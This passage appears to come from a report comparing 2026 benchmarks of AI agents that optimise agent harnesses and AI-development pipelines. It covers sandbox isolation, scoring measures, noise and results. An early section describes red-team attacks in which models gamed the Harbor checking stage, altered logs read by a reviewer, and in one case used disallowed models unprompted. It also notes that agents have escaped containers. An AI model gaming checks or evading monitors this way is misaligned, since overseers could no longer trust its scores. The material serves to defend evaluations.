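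Perfect agreement on eight runs is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%, at 95% confidence. Only one of the eight runs was not a violation, so the test gives almost no information about false alarms. More importantly, the test covers runs under extreme pressure, where violations may be easier to spot than in ordinary runs. The auditor could have missed subtle violations among the 112 runs it did not flag.

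Zhou and colleagues looked for weaknesses more aggressively while building Singularity-Bench. They studied version 0.15.0 of Harbor, a widely used framework in which Lu and colleagues also run their optimisers. Harbor runs an agent in a restricted container and then checks its work in a more privileged one. Zhou and colleagues had three language models examine the benchmark and propose ways to gain an unfair advantage, then had a fourth carry out the plans.

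Many of the plans worked even though the team had switched off internet access, and the successful ones affected all six of the benchmark's tasks. Most succeeded because the checking stage trusted something the agent had been able to influence, such as its submitted code or the environment it left behind. The team then added a language model to review each run against a checklist, but some attacks still succeeded, partly because the agent could alter the records the reviewer read. The verdict of any auditor, including the one in the Meta-Agent Challenge, is only as reliable as the evidence it uses.

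In response, the team built Breakwater, an extension of Harbor with five safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it protects |
|---|---|
| **A comparison of the environment's programs before and after the agent's work, with automatic failure if they differ** | The software that the check depends on |
| **A router that blocks unauthorised model calls** | The rules on which models the agent may use |
| **A forced stop of everything the agent left running** | The checking stage |
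| **A log outside the container, which the agent can neither read nor change** | The evidence for the reviewer |
| **A separate restricted stage for running the submitted code** | The verifier and the reviewer |

Breakwater caught all 22 attacks that Zhou and colleagues list against plain Harbor and all 6 that they list against Harbor with a reviewer. The lists contain only a selection of the successful attacks, so they don't show how often Harbor fails. The test also favoured Breakwater, since the same team designed it to stop weaknesses they had already found. A test against new attacks from people who had not helped build it would be more informative.

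The agents in this study were told to attack, so their success shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would happen in normal use. Zhou and colleagues mention one agent that broke the rules without being told to. In an informal run of an earlier version of the harness task, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested its work on models that the rules did not allow.

### What isolation cannot secure

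Even perfect isolation only guarantees that the score came from the official procedure. If the procedure rewards the wrong thing, an optimiser can exploit it without breaking any rule. For example, if a verifier accepted any reply that contained the right figure, a target agent that listed ten plausible figures in each reply would score well, and the server would record its scores correctly. HarnessOpt-Bench takes its verifiers unchanged from the source datasets and so inherits their flaws. Evo-Bench uses a language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to grade many of its tasks, and an optimiser might find a style of answer that this model grades more favourably.

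Designers can add checks that a good score means what it is supposed to mean. Singularity-Bench's pre-training task scores submissions by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To catch submissions that get a good perplexity without being working language models, Zhou and colleagues also have each model complete the final words of 500 private passages, and reject it if it gets none right. A reviewing model also uses the result to judge whether the reported perplexity is plausible. People still need to review the decisions of automated checks like these. In one case the reviewing model failed a submission, but the team found a programming bug that did not affect the perplexity and accepted the score.

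Isolation also has no effect on answers that the models memorised before the run, or on live services outside the benchmark. Several of VeRO's target agents use Wikipedia and web search, whose results change over time, so the same candidate may score differently a month later. Ursekar and colleagues suggest using saved copies of the search results to make evaluations repeatable.

A third limit is that the evaluation stays the same throughout a run. Ursekar and colleagues describe HarnessOpt-Bench as "hack-resistant, not hackproof" because repeated feedback may reward strategies that suit only its particular cases, tools and verifiers. They propose that future versions vary all three slightly from run to run. An optimiser could not then rely on accidental features of the set-up, but it would be harder to compare optimisers because the variation would add noise, so each comparison would need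 more runs.

*Who Grades the Agent?* assumes that containers and virtual machines enforce the boundaries their operators set, though it notes that AI agents have already escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines. It relies on defensive security programmes to fix such bugs. The assumption that these boundaries hold will get harder to defend as optimisers improve, because the skills that make a model good at editing complex software also help it find faults in the software that confines it.

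The trusted software can also enforce the wrong rule, because the server applies whatever limits are in its settings. A mistake in HarnessOpt-Bench's case allowance, for example, would change how much evidence an optimiser could gather.

### What the protection costs

Running every attempt in its own sandbox takes a lot of infrastructure. An OfficeQA run that used its full allowance would need 588 sandboxes during the search, and scoring the nominated candidate three times on each of the 99 test questions would need another 297. Every added part, such as a gateway, a router or a log, might also contain bugs, so *Who Grades the Agent?* counts attacks on the evaluation framework's own components among the threats a benchmark has to handle.

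Strict checks can penalise honest work too. Breakwater fails any submission if the programs in the agent's environment have changed, so it could fail an agent that upgraded a tool for a legitimate reason. A clear warning in the instructions could prevent this, but the optimiser would then work under a restriction that few human engineers face.

The most visible drawback is the loss of internet access. Engineers who build AI systems constantly consult documentation, read papers and reuse open-source software. Zhou and colleagues block the internet in Singularity-Bench so that agents cannot get existing solutions. They have a strong reason to do so, because several of the human-built systems in the comparison are open source. An agent with internet access could meet the human standard for inference software by installing SGLang, the system it is supposed to compete with. But without access,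 the benchmark measures what an agent can build from its model's memory and its own experiments. A model trained on a lot of SGLang's code would still have an advantage.

The Meta-Agent Challenge lets the optimiser install extra Python packages and, in the science domain, run up to 2,500 web searches in each phase. Its ban on downloading the mathematics test problems is a written instruction, with a warning that the network is monitored. PostTrainBench gives agents full internet access and relies on a language model to find violations after the run. Both benchmarks make working conditions more realistic by replacing some enforcement with detection, which can miss violations.

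The restrictions probably do little harm to the ranking of optimisers, since every entrant works under the same ones. They matter more for Singularity-Bench's larger question of how far agents can take over AI development, because an agent's score without the internet may understate what it could do with normal access to tools and documentation.

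## Turning test scores into a measure of gain

To judge an optimiser from its official test score, a benchmark has to compare that score with a reference point and estimate how much of the difference is luck. The 2026 benchmarks use six main measures to answer different questions. In the formulas, $S^+$ is the submitted harness's test-split score and $S_0$ is the seed's.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
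|---|---|---|
| **Raw score** | $S^+$ | How good is the finished agent? |
| **Lift** | $S^+ - S_0$ | How many points did the optimiser add? |
| **Normalised gain** | $\dfrac{S^+ - S_0}{1 - S_0}$ | What share of the possible improvement did it capture? |
| **Ratio to a human-built system** | $\dfrac{S^+}{S_{\text{human}}}$ | How close is the result to what engineers have built? |
| **Singularity-Index** | Average of six such ratios | How close is an agent to human-built systems across AI development? |
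| **Anytime Validation Score** | Average, over rounds, of the best validation score so far | How quickly did the optimiser find a good harness? |

### Raw score, lift and normalised gain

Evo-Bench ranks optimisers by a raw score, a weighted average of the finished agent's scores in search (0.4), office (0.4) and general (0.2) tasks. The top harness scored 44.5, 41.6 and 59.4 in these domains, for a raw score of 46.3. This includes the 29.7 that the seed scored before any editing, so the optimiser added a lift of 16.6 points.

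Lift is hard to compare between tasks, because a seed that scores 0.9 can improve by at most 0.1, while a seed that scores 0.2 can improve by up to 0.8. HarnessOpt-Bench uses normalised gain, which is the lift divided by the largest lift possible. On OfficeQA the seed scores 0.341, which leaves 0.659 to gain. The best optimiser configuration had a normalised gain of 0.63, so its final score was about $0.341 + 0.63 \times 0.659 = 0.756$. On GAIA the seed scores zero, so normalised gain equals the raw score.

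Within a single task, all three measures rank optimisers in the same order, because the seed's score is constant. The rankings can differ when a benchmark averages over tasks. Suppose optimiser A raises the score on one task from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves another at 0.8, while optimiser B leaves the first at 0.2 and raises the second from 0.8 to 0.9. A has the higher average lift (10 points against 5), but B has the higher average normalised gain (0.25 against 0.125).

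Normalised gain becomes unstable when the seed is close to the ceiling, because the small denominator magnifies everything, including noise:

| Seed score | Normalised gain from 5 extra points | Effect of 3 points of noise | Gain if the new harness scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.05 | ±0.03 | 0 |
| **0.341** | 0.08 | ±0.05 | −0.52 |
| **0.87** | 0.38 | ±0.23 | −6.7 |
| **0.95** | 1.00 | ±0.60 | −19 |

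On VeRO's MATH task, where the seed scores 0.87, normalising would stretch the two-point spread between optimisers to a range from −0.08 to +0.08. One broken submission on such a task could also outweigh an optimiser's results on several others. None of HarnessOpt-Bench's seeds scores close enough to the maximum for this to matter.

The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If some cases have wrong reference answers, or the target model cannot solve them under any harness, the largest possible gain is smaller than $1 - S_0$, and normalised gain understates how much of that gain the optimiser achieved.

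### Comparison with a human-built system

A human-built harness is a more realistic upper reference point than a perfect score. Huang and colleagues combine three existing harnesses, one for each Evo-Bench domain, into a baseline that scores 47.5. The top optimiser gained 16.6 of the 17.8 points between the seed and this baseline, or 93%.

The result depends on which human-built system the designers choose as the baseline. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues found that 5 of 39 optimiser configurations beat the human baseline, one of them by 0.557 to 0.555. For software engineering and command-line work, the team tested two human-built agents, Terminus-2 and OpenHands. The count of five uses the stronger agent, Terminus-2, as the baseline in those two domains. Seven configurations would have won if the baseline there had been OpenHands.

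Zhou and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number for Singularity-Bench:

$$I = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} r_k, \qquad r_k = \begin{cases} h_k / s_k & \text{for pre-training} \\ s_k / h_k & \text{for the other five tasks} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_k$ is the agent's score on task $k$ and $h_k$ is the human-built system's. The pre-training ratio is upside down because the score there is perplexity, and lower is better. The cluster-management score combines meeting response-time targets with completing requests. A failed task counts as zero, and an index of 1 means parity with the human-built systems on average. For the highest-scoring agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the calculation is:

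| Task | Agent | Human-built system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| **Mid-training** | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| **Post-training** | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
| **Inference** | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.41 |
| **Agent harness** | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
| **Cluster management** | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |
| **Average** | | | **1.25** |

Mid-training accounts for more than half of the index's excess over 1. Because Zhou and colleagues do not cap the ratios, one high ratio can offset several below 1. The index is therefore best read alongside the six ratios.

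The index also gives credit for the starting point because it doesn't subtract the seed score. In post-training, the model already solves 0.384 of the tasks before the agent trains it. An agent that returned it unchanged would get a ratio of 0.71, if the benchmark accepted the submission. GLM 5.3 working through Codex scored 0.399 on this task, a ratio of 0.74, but it improved the model by only 1.5 points, about a tenth of the 15.5 points that the human-built recipe added. The index suits Zhou and colleagues' question of whether an agent's system could replace a human-built one, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent improved what it started with.

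### Measuring how fast an optimiser improves

Evo-Bench's Anytime Validation Score is about the course of the search. If $S_t^*$ is the best validation score up to round $t$, and the budget is $b$ rounds, then

$$S_t^* = \max_{i \le t} S(H_i; \mathcal{D}^{\text{val}}), \qquad \text{AnytimeVal} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{b} S_t^*$$

When a run stops early, its best score fills the remaining rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 46.5 in round 3 and never beat it, so 18 of the 20 terms in its Anytime Validation Score are 46.5, and the overall score is 45.4. Kimi K2.7 Code took until round 13 to reach 45.9 and scored 43.4 on the same measure.

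The Anytime Validation Score ignores which version the optimiser finally submits, so it rewards finding a good harness early even if the optimiser later discards it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted its last version, which scored 42.6 on validation, while Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version and submitted that. The score also averages best scores on validation cases, so it has selection bias and can't replace a test score.

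### Three layers of noise

Each of these measures starts from a test score that would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. The variation comes from the target agent's randomness, the choice of test cases, and the optimiser, which writes a different harness each time it runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the target agent's randomness by running coding agents ten times each on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes its output deterministic. Runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different solutions.

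The typical standard deviation in that study was 1.5 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a similar agent would have a standard deviation of about 4 points on a 66-case test split, the size HarnessOpt-Bench uses for two of its tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 3.99 points across ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

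The choice of test cases adds uncertainty about how the agent would do on other cases of the same kind. Suppose the agent passes case $x$ with probability $p_x$, and the benchmark scores each of $n$ cases $K$ times. The variance of the average score is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{K} + \text{Var}(p_x)\right)$$

The fraction with $K$ comes from the agent's randomness, and $\text{Var}(p_x)$ comes from the choice of cases. Repeated scoring reduces only the first. If an agent has an 80% chance on half of 99 cases and a 20% chance on the others, the standard deviation of its average score is 5.0 points with one scoring per case and 3.8 with three. It would still be 3.0 with unlimited scorings.

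Comparing optimisers on the same cases removes part of the uncertainty that comes from sampling, since a hard sample is hard for all of them. But some cases suit one agent better than another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an analysis in which the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, while the match between agent and task explained 7 to 23%. A different sample of tasks could therefore change which agent scores highest.

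Variation between runs of the same optimiser is often the largest of the three. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Lu and colleagues ran each configuration three times, and in 13 of the 39 configurations the scores had a standard deviation above 0.1, compared with at most 0.053 for the human-built agents. The human-built agents' code does not change between runs, so their variation comes only from running and grading them. The rest of the optimisers' variation must come from differences in what they built.

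A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, and some of the large ones come from a single failed run. In the science domain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0.000, and the average of 0.383 is not close to any of them. Lu and colleagues trace several zero scores to target agents that did not save partial answers and lost everything when time ran out. It would be useful to report both the average and how often an optimiser's result fails completely.

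Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separated the optimiser's variation from evaluation noise more systematically. They studied seven methods for improving prompts, memories or harnesses, usually running each one eight times per model and benchmark, and evaluated every result eight or sixteen times. They measured evaluation noise by evaluating the same result repeatedly, and found a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points. They measured the optimiser's variation by comparing the averages of separate runs, and found that it ranged from 0 to 12.3 points.

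Part of the variation between runs arises during the search. Eight runs of the same method begin from the same starting point, but each accepts or rejects edits based on noisy scores, so the runs drift apart. Zeng and colleagues followed two methods round by round on command-line tasks, and by the last round the standard deviation between runs had grown to between 2 and 5 points.

### Resolution bands and repeated runs

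To reduce the effect of the target agent's randomness, HarnessOpt-Bench runs the nominated harness three times on every test case and averages the results, as it does for the seed. Ursekar and colleagues score one candidate twice on the same cases to estimate how much randomness remains. They convert the median gap between the two scores to the scale of normalised gain with three scorings, which gives the task's *resolution band*. They treat any difference smaller than this as unresolved.

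| Task | Test cases | Resolution band (normalised gain) | Band in points of raw score | Standard deviation between runs (normalised gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OfficeQA** | 99 | ±0.045 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| **BrowseComp-Plus** | 66 | ±0.066 | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| **Terminal-Bench** | 36 | ±0.054 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| **GAIA** | 66 | ±0.035 | 3.5 | 0.07 |

The band is a lenient threshold. Because it is based on a median, about half of repeat scorings of an identical harness should differ by more than the band. If the noise is normally distributed, chance would produce a gap of about three bands or more (0.13 on OfficeQA) about 5% of the time. Ursekar and colleagues say the bands are descriptive and do not replace a significance test.

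The bands also leave out variation between runs of the optimiser, because they compare two scorings of one finished harness. Ursekar and colleagues ran each configuration twice and published both results. The last column of the table uses those pairs to give a rough estimate of how much two runs differ, pooled over the ten configurations on each task. On BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench the estimate is close to the band, so two runs differ about as much as scoring noise alone would cause. On GAIA it is twice the band, and on OfficeQA nearly three times. For example, Kimi K3 using opencode had a gain of 0.23 in one OfficeQA run and 0.59 in the other.

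Scoring the same harness more often does not help with this. If $\sigma_{\text{opt}}$ is the standard deviation between the harnesses an optimiser produces and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ that of a single evaluation, the average of $R$ runs, each scored $K$ times, has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{K}\right)$$

so only more runs reduce the optimiser's part. Zeng and colleagues give the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level:

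$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2 \left(\sigma_{\text{opt}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2\right)$$

Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results in nine papers and found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Detecting a margin that size takes 23 runs of each method when the combined standard deviation is 4.1 points, which is typical of command-line tasks. Only 6 of the 171 results averaged over more than one run. Zeng and colleagues also simulated a results table with one run per method and found that, on command-line tasks, it would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

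HarnessOpt-Bench uses two runs per configuration, for which the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.33 in normalised gain on OfficeQA and 0.16 on BrowseComp-Plus. More runs would be expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol's single run in Evo-Bench cost over $500 in optimiser inference, so 23 runs would cost at least $11,500 for one optimiser on one benchmark, excluding the cost of the target agent.

### A gain of seven cases

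A few cases can make a large difference to scores in Evo-Bench's general-agent domain, which has 64 test cases. Huang and colleagues ran each optimiser once. The seed solved 31 cases, a score of 48.4, and the best two optimisers each solved 38, a score of 59.4. The gain of 11.0 points therefore comes from seven cases. Huang and colleagues call it a milestone that the evolved harnesses surpassed a human-built one in this domain, but the human-built harness solved 36 cases, only two fewer than the best evolved harnesses.

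A score near 50% on 64 cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/64}$, or about 6 points. For the difference between two such independent scores, the standard error is almost 9 points. The gain of 11.0 is therefore about 1.25 standard errors, and differences at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different cases, which wastes information. Both harnesses attempted the same 64, so a *paired comparison* can ignore every case on which they agree and look only at those that one solved and the other did not. The sign test asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each of these cases were equally likely to favour either harness. The totals fix the difference at seven, but many splits are compatible with it:

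| Solved only by the new harness | Solved only by the seed | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | 0 | 1.6% |
| **8** | 1 | 3.9% |
| **9** | 2 | 6.5% |
| **12** | 5 | 14% |
| **15** | 8 | 21% |

A net gain of seven cases is fairly strong evidence of a real improvement if the new harness also solved everything the seed did. If it instead gained fifteen cases and lost eight, pairing the results barely helps. Publishing the results for each case would show which happened.

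The domain's scoring adds noise because a case counts only if the agent passes it in all three attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each attempt passes the case 51% of the time, so the result is close to a coin toss. HarnessOpt-Bench also uses three attempts per case but averages them, which gives about a fifth of the variance for the same agent. Requiring three successes is reasonable for measuring reliability, but it makes small differences harder to detect.

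Zhou and colleagues used paired sign tests in Singularity-Bench. In post-training, the model trained by Opus 5.5 and the one trained with the human-built recipe each solved 18 tasks that the other failed, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two perform on par. But with 36 disagreements over 173 tasks, a true difference of up to about 7 percentage points in either direction would also fit the data. The harness comparison is even less reliable because each score averages only 15 results, including three successful bug fixes for Opus 5.5 and two for Claude Code. Without its third fix, Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.401, below Claude Code's 0.438.

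A paired comparison shows whether one harness is better than another, but a single run cannot show whether the optimiser would usually write a better one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test that was right about the two runs it compared but could not show that the methods behind them differed. Qwen3.7-Max, one of the two optimisers with the 11.0-point gain, also worked on the Evo-Bench seed with GLM-5.2 as the target model, and the general score fell from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss of 17 cases. The change of target model may explain some of the difference, but the drop is still a reason to be cautious about the gain.

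### Why HarnessOpt-Bench reports tiers

To compare optimiser models over several tasks, Ursekar and colleagues combine normalised gains into a composite score. Gains are much larger on OfficeQA than on Terminal-Bench, so they first allow for the differences between tasks. Their model splits the average gain $\bar{g}_{mt}$ of model $m$ on task $t$ into parts:

$$\bar{g}_{mt} = \mu + a_t + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

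where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_t$ is how easy the task is to improve, $\lambda_m$ is the contribution of the optimiser model, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is what is left over. Every model attempted every task, so the estimate of $\lambda_m$ is simply the model's average gain minus the average over all models:

$$\hat{\lambda}_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \bar{g}_{mt} - \frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m'}\sum_t \bar{g}_{m't}$$

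with $T$ tasks and $M$ models. The calculation uses only runs through the shared coding tool, opencode, and leaves out GAIA because its zero baseline makes the gain a raw score. Claude Opus 5, for example, had gains of 0.63, 0.48 and 0.29 on the other three tasks, an average of 0.47. The average over all five models was 0.24, so its composite score is about +0.23.

Ursekar and colleagues estimate that repeating the experiment would move these scores by about 0.058, and they start a new tier wherever neighbouring scores differ by more than that. The top tier has one model, the middle tier has three, with scores from +0.029 to −0.069, and the bottom tier has one, with −0.174. They do not claim an order within the middle tier, because differences there are often smaller than the variation between runs. The spread between paired runs supports this, as it implies a standard error of about 0.05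 for the difference between two models' composite scores. The gap of 0.2 between the top model and the next is therefore about four standard errors, while the gaps within the middle tier are at most two.

The tiers are somewhat arbitrary. The best and worst models in the middle tier are 0.098 apart, more than the 0.058 threshold, and the same rule would have put them in separate tiers if a third model had not scored between them. The composite score also depends on which models are compared, so adding a strong model would lower the others' scores even if their harnesses had not changed.

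## What the scores say about optimiser quality

In each of the five main benchmarks, some optimisers made large improvements and others made almost none. Gains also differed so much between tasks that an optimiser's average score leaves out a good deal about how it performed on each one.

### Results from February to November 2026

In the VeRO study, Ursekar and colleagues ran each of eight optimiser configurations three times on each of five tasks. Six configurations used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser model, one used Claude Opus 4.5 and one used GPT-5.2-Codex. The target model was always GPT-4.1 mini. Averaged over the five tasks, the seeds scored 0.50 and the eight configurations scored between 0.52 and 0.61.

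| Task | Seed | Range of the eight configurations | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA (questions that take several steps)** | 0.07 | 0.07–0.26 | +0.09 |
| **Retail help desk** | 0.38 | 0.38–0.55 | +0.07 |
| **SimpleQA (factual questions)** | 0.61 | 0.60–0.74 | +0.07 |
| **GPQA (graduate-level science)** | 0.60 | 0.58–0.65 | +0.02 |
| **MATH (competition mathematics)** | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.00 |

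Nearly all the improvement came from the three tasks that require tools. The GAIA gain is probably too high, because the team measured it on the same questions they used to choose the best version. Even so, scores clearly rose more on the tool tasks than on science or mathematics, where no configuration gained more than 5 points.

The Meta-Agent Challenge asks more of the optimiser, which has to write a whole agent. Lu and colleagues tested 39 combinations of optimiser model and domain, with three runs each, and compared the results with human-built agents. The target model was Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for software engineering and command-line work. Five combinations beat the human-built agent:

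| Domain | Optimiser model | Average score | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.733 |
| **Mathematics** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| **Competitive programming** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| **Command-line work** | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.393 | 0.326 |
| **Command-line work** | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.345 | 0.326 |

Three of the five margins are under 2 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs. At the low end, the agents that Kimi K2.5 wrote for competitive programming averaged 0.027, and those that MiniMax-M2.7 wrote for software engineering averaged 0.004.

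The human-built agents also varied in strength across domains. In mathematics, science and competitive programming, the baseline seems to be Lu and colleagues' "naive agent", a minimal program with standard prompts that they describe as a lower bound. If so, after up to 12 hours of development, 18 of the 21 combinations in those domains scored below a minimal agent, which is a worse result than failing to match expert engineering.

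HarnessOpt-Bench, from August, has 111 scored runs. Ursekar and colleagues paired each of five optimiser models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra from OpenAI, and Kimi K3) with two coding tools, and ran each pairing twice on each of four tasks. The remaining runs covered more coding tools on GAIA and earlier model releases on OfficeQA. Opus 5 in the shared tool, opencode, did best on all three tasks with a working seed, achieving 63% of the possible improvement on OfficeQA, 48% on BrowseComp-Plus and 29% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved at most 14% on OfficeQA and roughly none on the other two.

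In Evo-Bench, published the same month, Huang and colleagues tested nine optimiser models, with one run each. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 46.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 45.8 and GLM-5.2 with 43.5. The seed scored 29.7 and the combination of human-built harnesses 47.5. A single run cannot separate the top two, but the differences between domains are large:

| Domain | Seed | Range of the nine optimisers | Human-built harness |
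|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | 11.7 | 24.2–46.5 | 46.7 |
| **Office work** | 38.4 | 37.8–41.7 | 43.9 |
| **General tasks** | 48.4 | 48.4–59.4 | 56.3 |
| **Overall** | 29.7 | 35.9–46.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol added the web tools that the seed lacks and a cleaner that reduces a page to its text and links. It also wrote a router that gives each kind of task its own prompts and tools. For office tasks, it told the agent to record which file, page or spreadsheet cell each piece of evidence came from and to recalculate important figures. This gained only 3.2 points.

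Huang and colleagues criticise even this harness for treating symptoms. When a change helped one domain and hurt another, GPT-5.6 Sol separated the domains instead of looking for a mechanism that would work in both. The harness's planning component stayed passive, and its checking component rejected almost nothing. The extra quality was also expensive. GLM-5.2 came within 3 points of the top score for under $40 of optimiser inference, less than a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost.

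In November, Zhou and colleagues published Singularity-Bench results for 11 agents, which combine seven models with two coding tools. An index of 1 means parity with the human-built systems.

| Agent | Index | Tasks won against the human-built system | Failed tasks | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5.5, Claude Code** | 1.25 | 5 | 0 | $425 |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex** | 0.97 | 3 | 0 | $85 |
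| **Opus 5, Claude Code** | 0.80 | 2 | 0 | $328 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex** | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | $4 |
| **GLM 5.3, Claude Code** | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | $52 |
| **Kimi K3, Codex** | 0.62 | 0 | 1 | $111 |
| **MiniMax M3, Claude Code** | 0.61 | 0 | 1 | $14 |
| **Kimi K3, Claude Code** | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | $85 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code** | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| **GLM 5.3, Codex** | 0.37 | 0 | 2 | $51 |
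| **MiniMax M3, Codex** | 0.22 | 0 | 2 | $31 |

Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system on five tasks and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 scored zero on the inference task. Opus 5.5's inference software earned more than SGLang, probably in part because it cut the wait for a first token among the slowest tenth of requests from at least 12 seconds to about half a second.

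In pre-training, Opus 5.5 beat a good general recipe, which is easier than beating a team working on the same problem. The recipe was a published one that Zhou and colleagues ran for 12 hours. Opus 5.5 reached a better score with about half the computation, partly because it lowered the learning rate gradually over the last 40% of its run, while the recipe did so only over the last 1.3%. Engineers with 12 hours to adapt the recipe to this hardware and deadline would probably have changed that too.

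The mid-training result, Opus 5.5's largest win, also has a fairly specific cause. The fixed reinforcement-learning stage that follows mostly teaches a model how to format its answers, so the score depends largely on the state of the model before that stage. Opus 5.5 trained the model on worked solutions in the formats that the hidden tests turned out to use. When it saw in its own trials that the model wrote whole programs where a test would expect a function, it added problems that ask for functions. All of the difference between agents came from mathematics and programming, because no submitted model did better than guessing on the science questions. This was good engineering, but it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is generally better at choosing training data.

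### Agents and conventional tuning algorithms

The comparisons so far are with human-built systems. In AgentHPOBench, the hyperparameter benchmark, Huai and colleagues compared 12 agents with random search and two tuning algorithms (TPE and a variant of BOHB) that use a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next settings. Each method had five tries on each of 30 tasks. The score is the fraction of the gap between a baseline run and the published result that the last try closed, limited to between −1 and 1.

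| Method | Average score | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.407 | 77% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.305 | 67% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 0.148 | 60% |
| **BOHB variant** | 0.018 | 46% |
| **Random search** | −0.034 | 49% |
| **TPE** | −0.113 | 40% |

The strongest agents did much better than the algorithms, and the weakest, such as Gemma2-2B, did no better than the BOHB variant. But the rules favour agents in at least two ways. Only the last of the five tries counts, and an agent can use it to go back to its best earlier settings, which random search does not do. Five tries is also very few for an algorithm that learns only from numbers, whereas an agent can read the task description and the training logs.

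An agent can also draw on its training for settings that usually work. Huai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B but withheld the results of its own tries, so it saw only the baseline run. Its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, still slightly above all three algorithms. Feedback therefore accounts for most of this agent's score, but prior knowledge alone was enough to match the algorithms. The experiment does not show whether agents would keep their lead over 50 or 100 tries, which would give conventional algorithms more results to learn from.

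Agents do worse when they have to invent a method than when they only choose its settings. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 140 tasks. In each task, the agent had to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the training objective, and could read the full code of the strongest human methods. On a scale where the best human method for a given measure scores 50, the best human methods averaged 42.6 over all settings. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 when it could run up to three tests. It beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, robotics and optimisation. The weaker models did better when asked to tune an existing method instead of inventing one. A high score on a tuning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can find new methods.

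### Why the scores do not form one trend

The headline results could be read as a steep curve. Few optimisers beat human-built agents in June, the best nearly matched a human-built harness in August, and one was ahead on average in November. But each benchmark changes almost everything about the comparison:

| Benchmark | Leading optimiser models tested | Target model | Starting point | Human-built comparison |
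|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VeRO** | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-4.1 mini | Simple working agents | None in the main study |
| **Meta-Agent Challenge** | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B or Claude Haiku 4.5 | A specification, with no agent | A minimal agent or an established framework |
| **HarnessOpt-Bench** | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | One of three, depending on the task | Three working agents and a stub | Off-the-shelf harnesses, for context |
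| **Evo-Bench** | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | An agent with only a command line | Three specialised harnesses |
| **Singularity-Bench** | Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | Depends on the task | Minimal code | Six production systems or published recipes |

GPT-5.6 Sol came first in Evo-Bench, where it raised the search score by 33 points. Ursekar and colleagues place it in the middle tier of HarnessOpt-Bench, where it captured less than 10% of the room for improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, which is also a search task. Part of the difference comes from the starting agents. The BrowseComp-Plus agent could already search its collection of documents, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to improve a search agent that worked, whereas in Evo-Bench it could gain by supplying missing tools. The different competitors and Evo-Bench's selection of responsive tasks may also have contributed.

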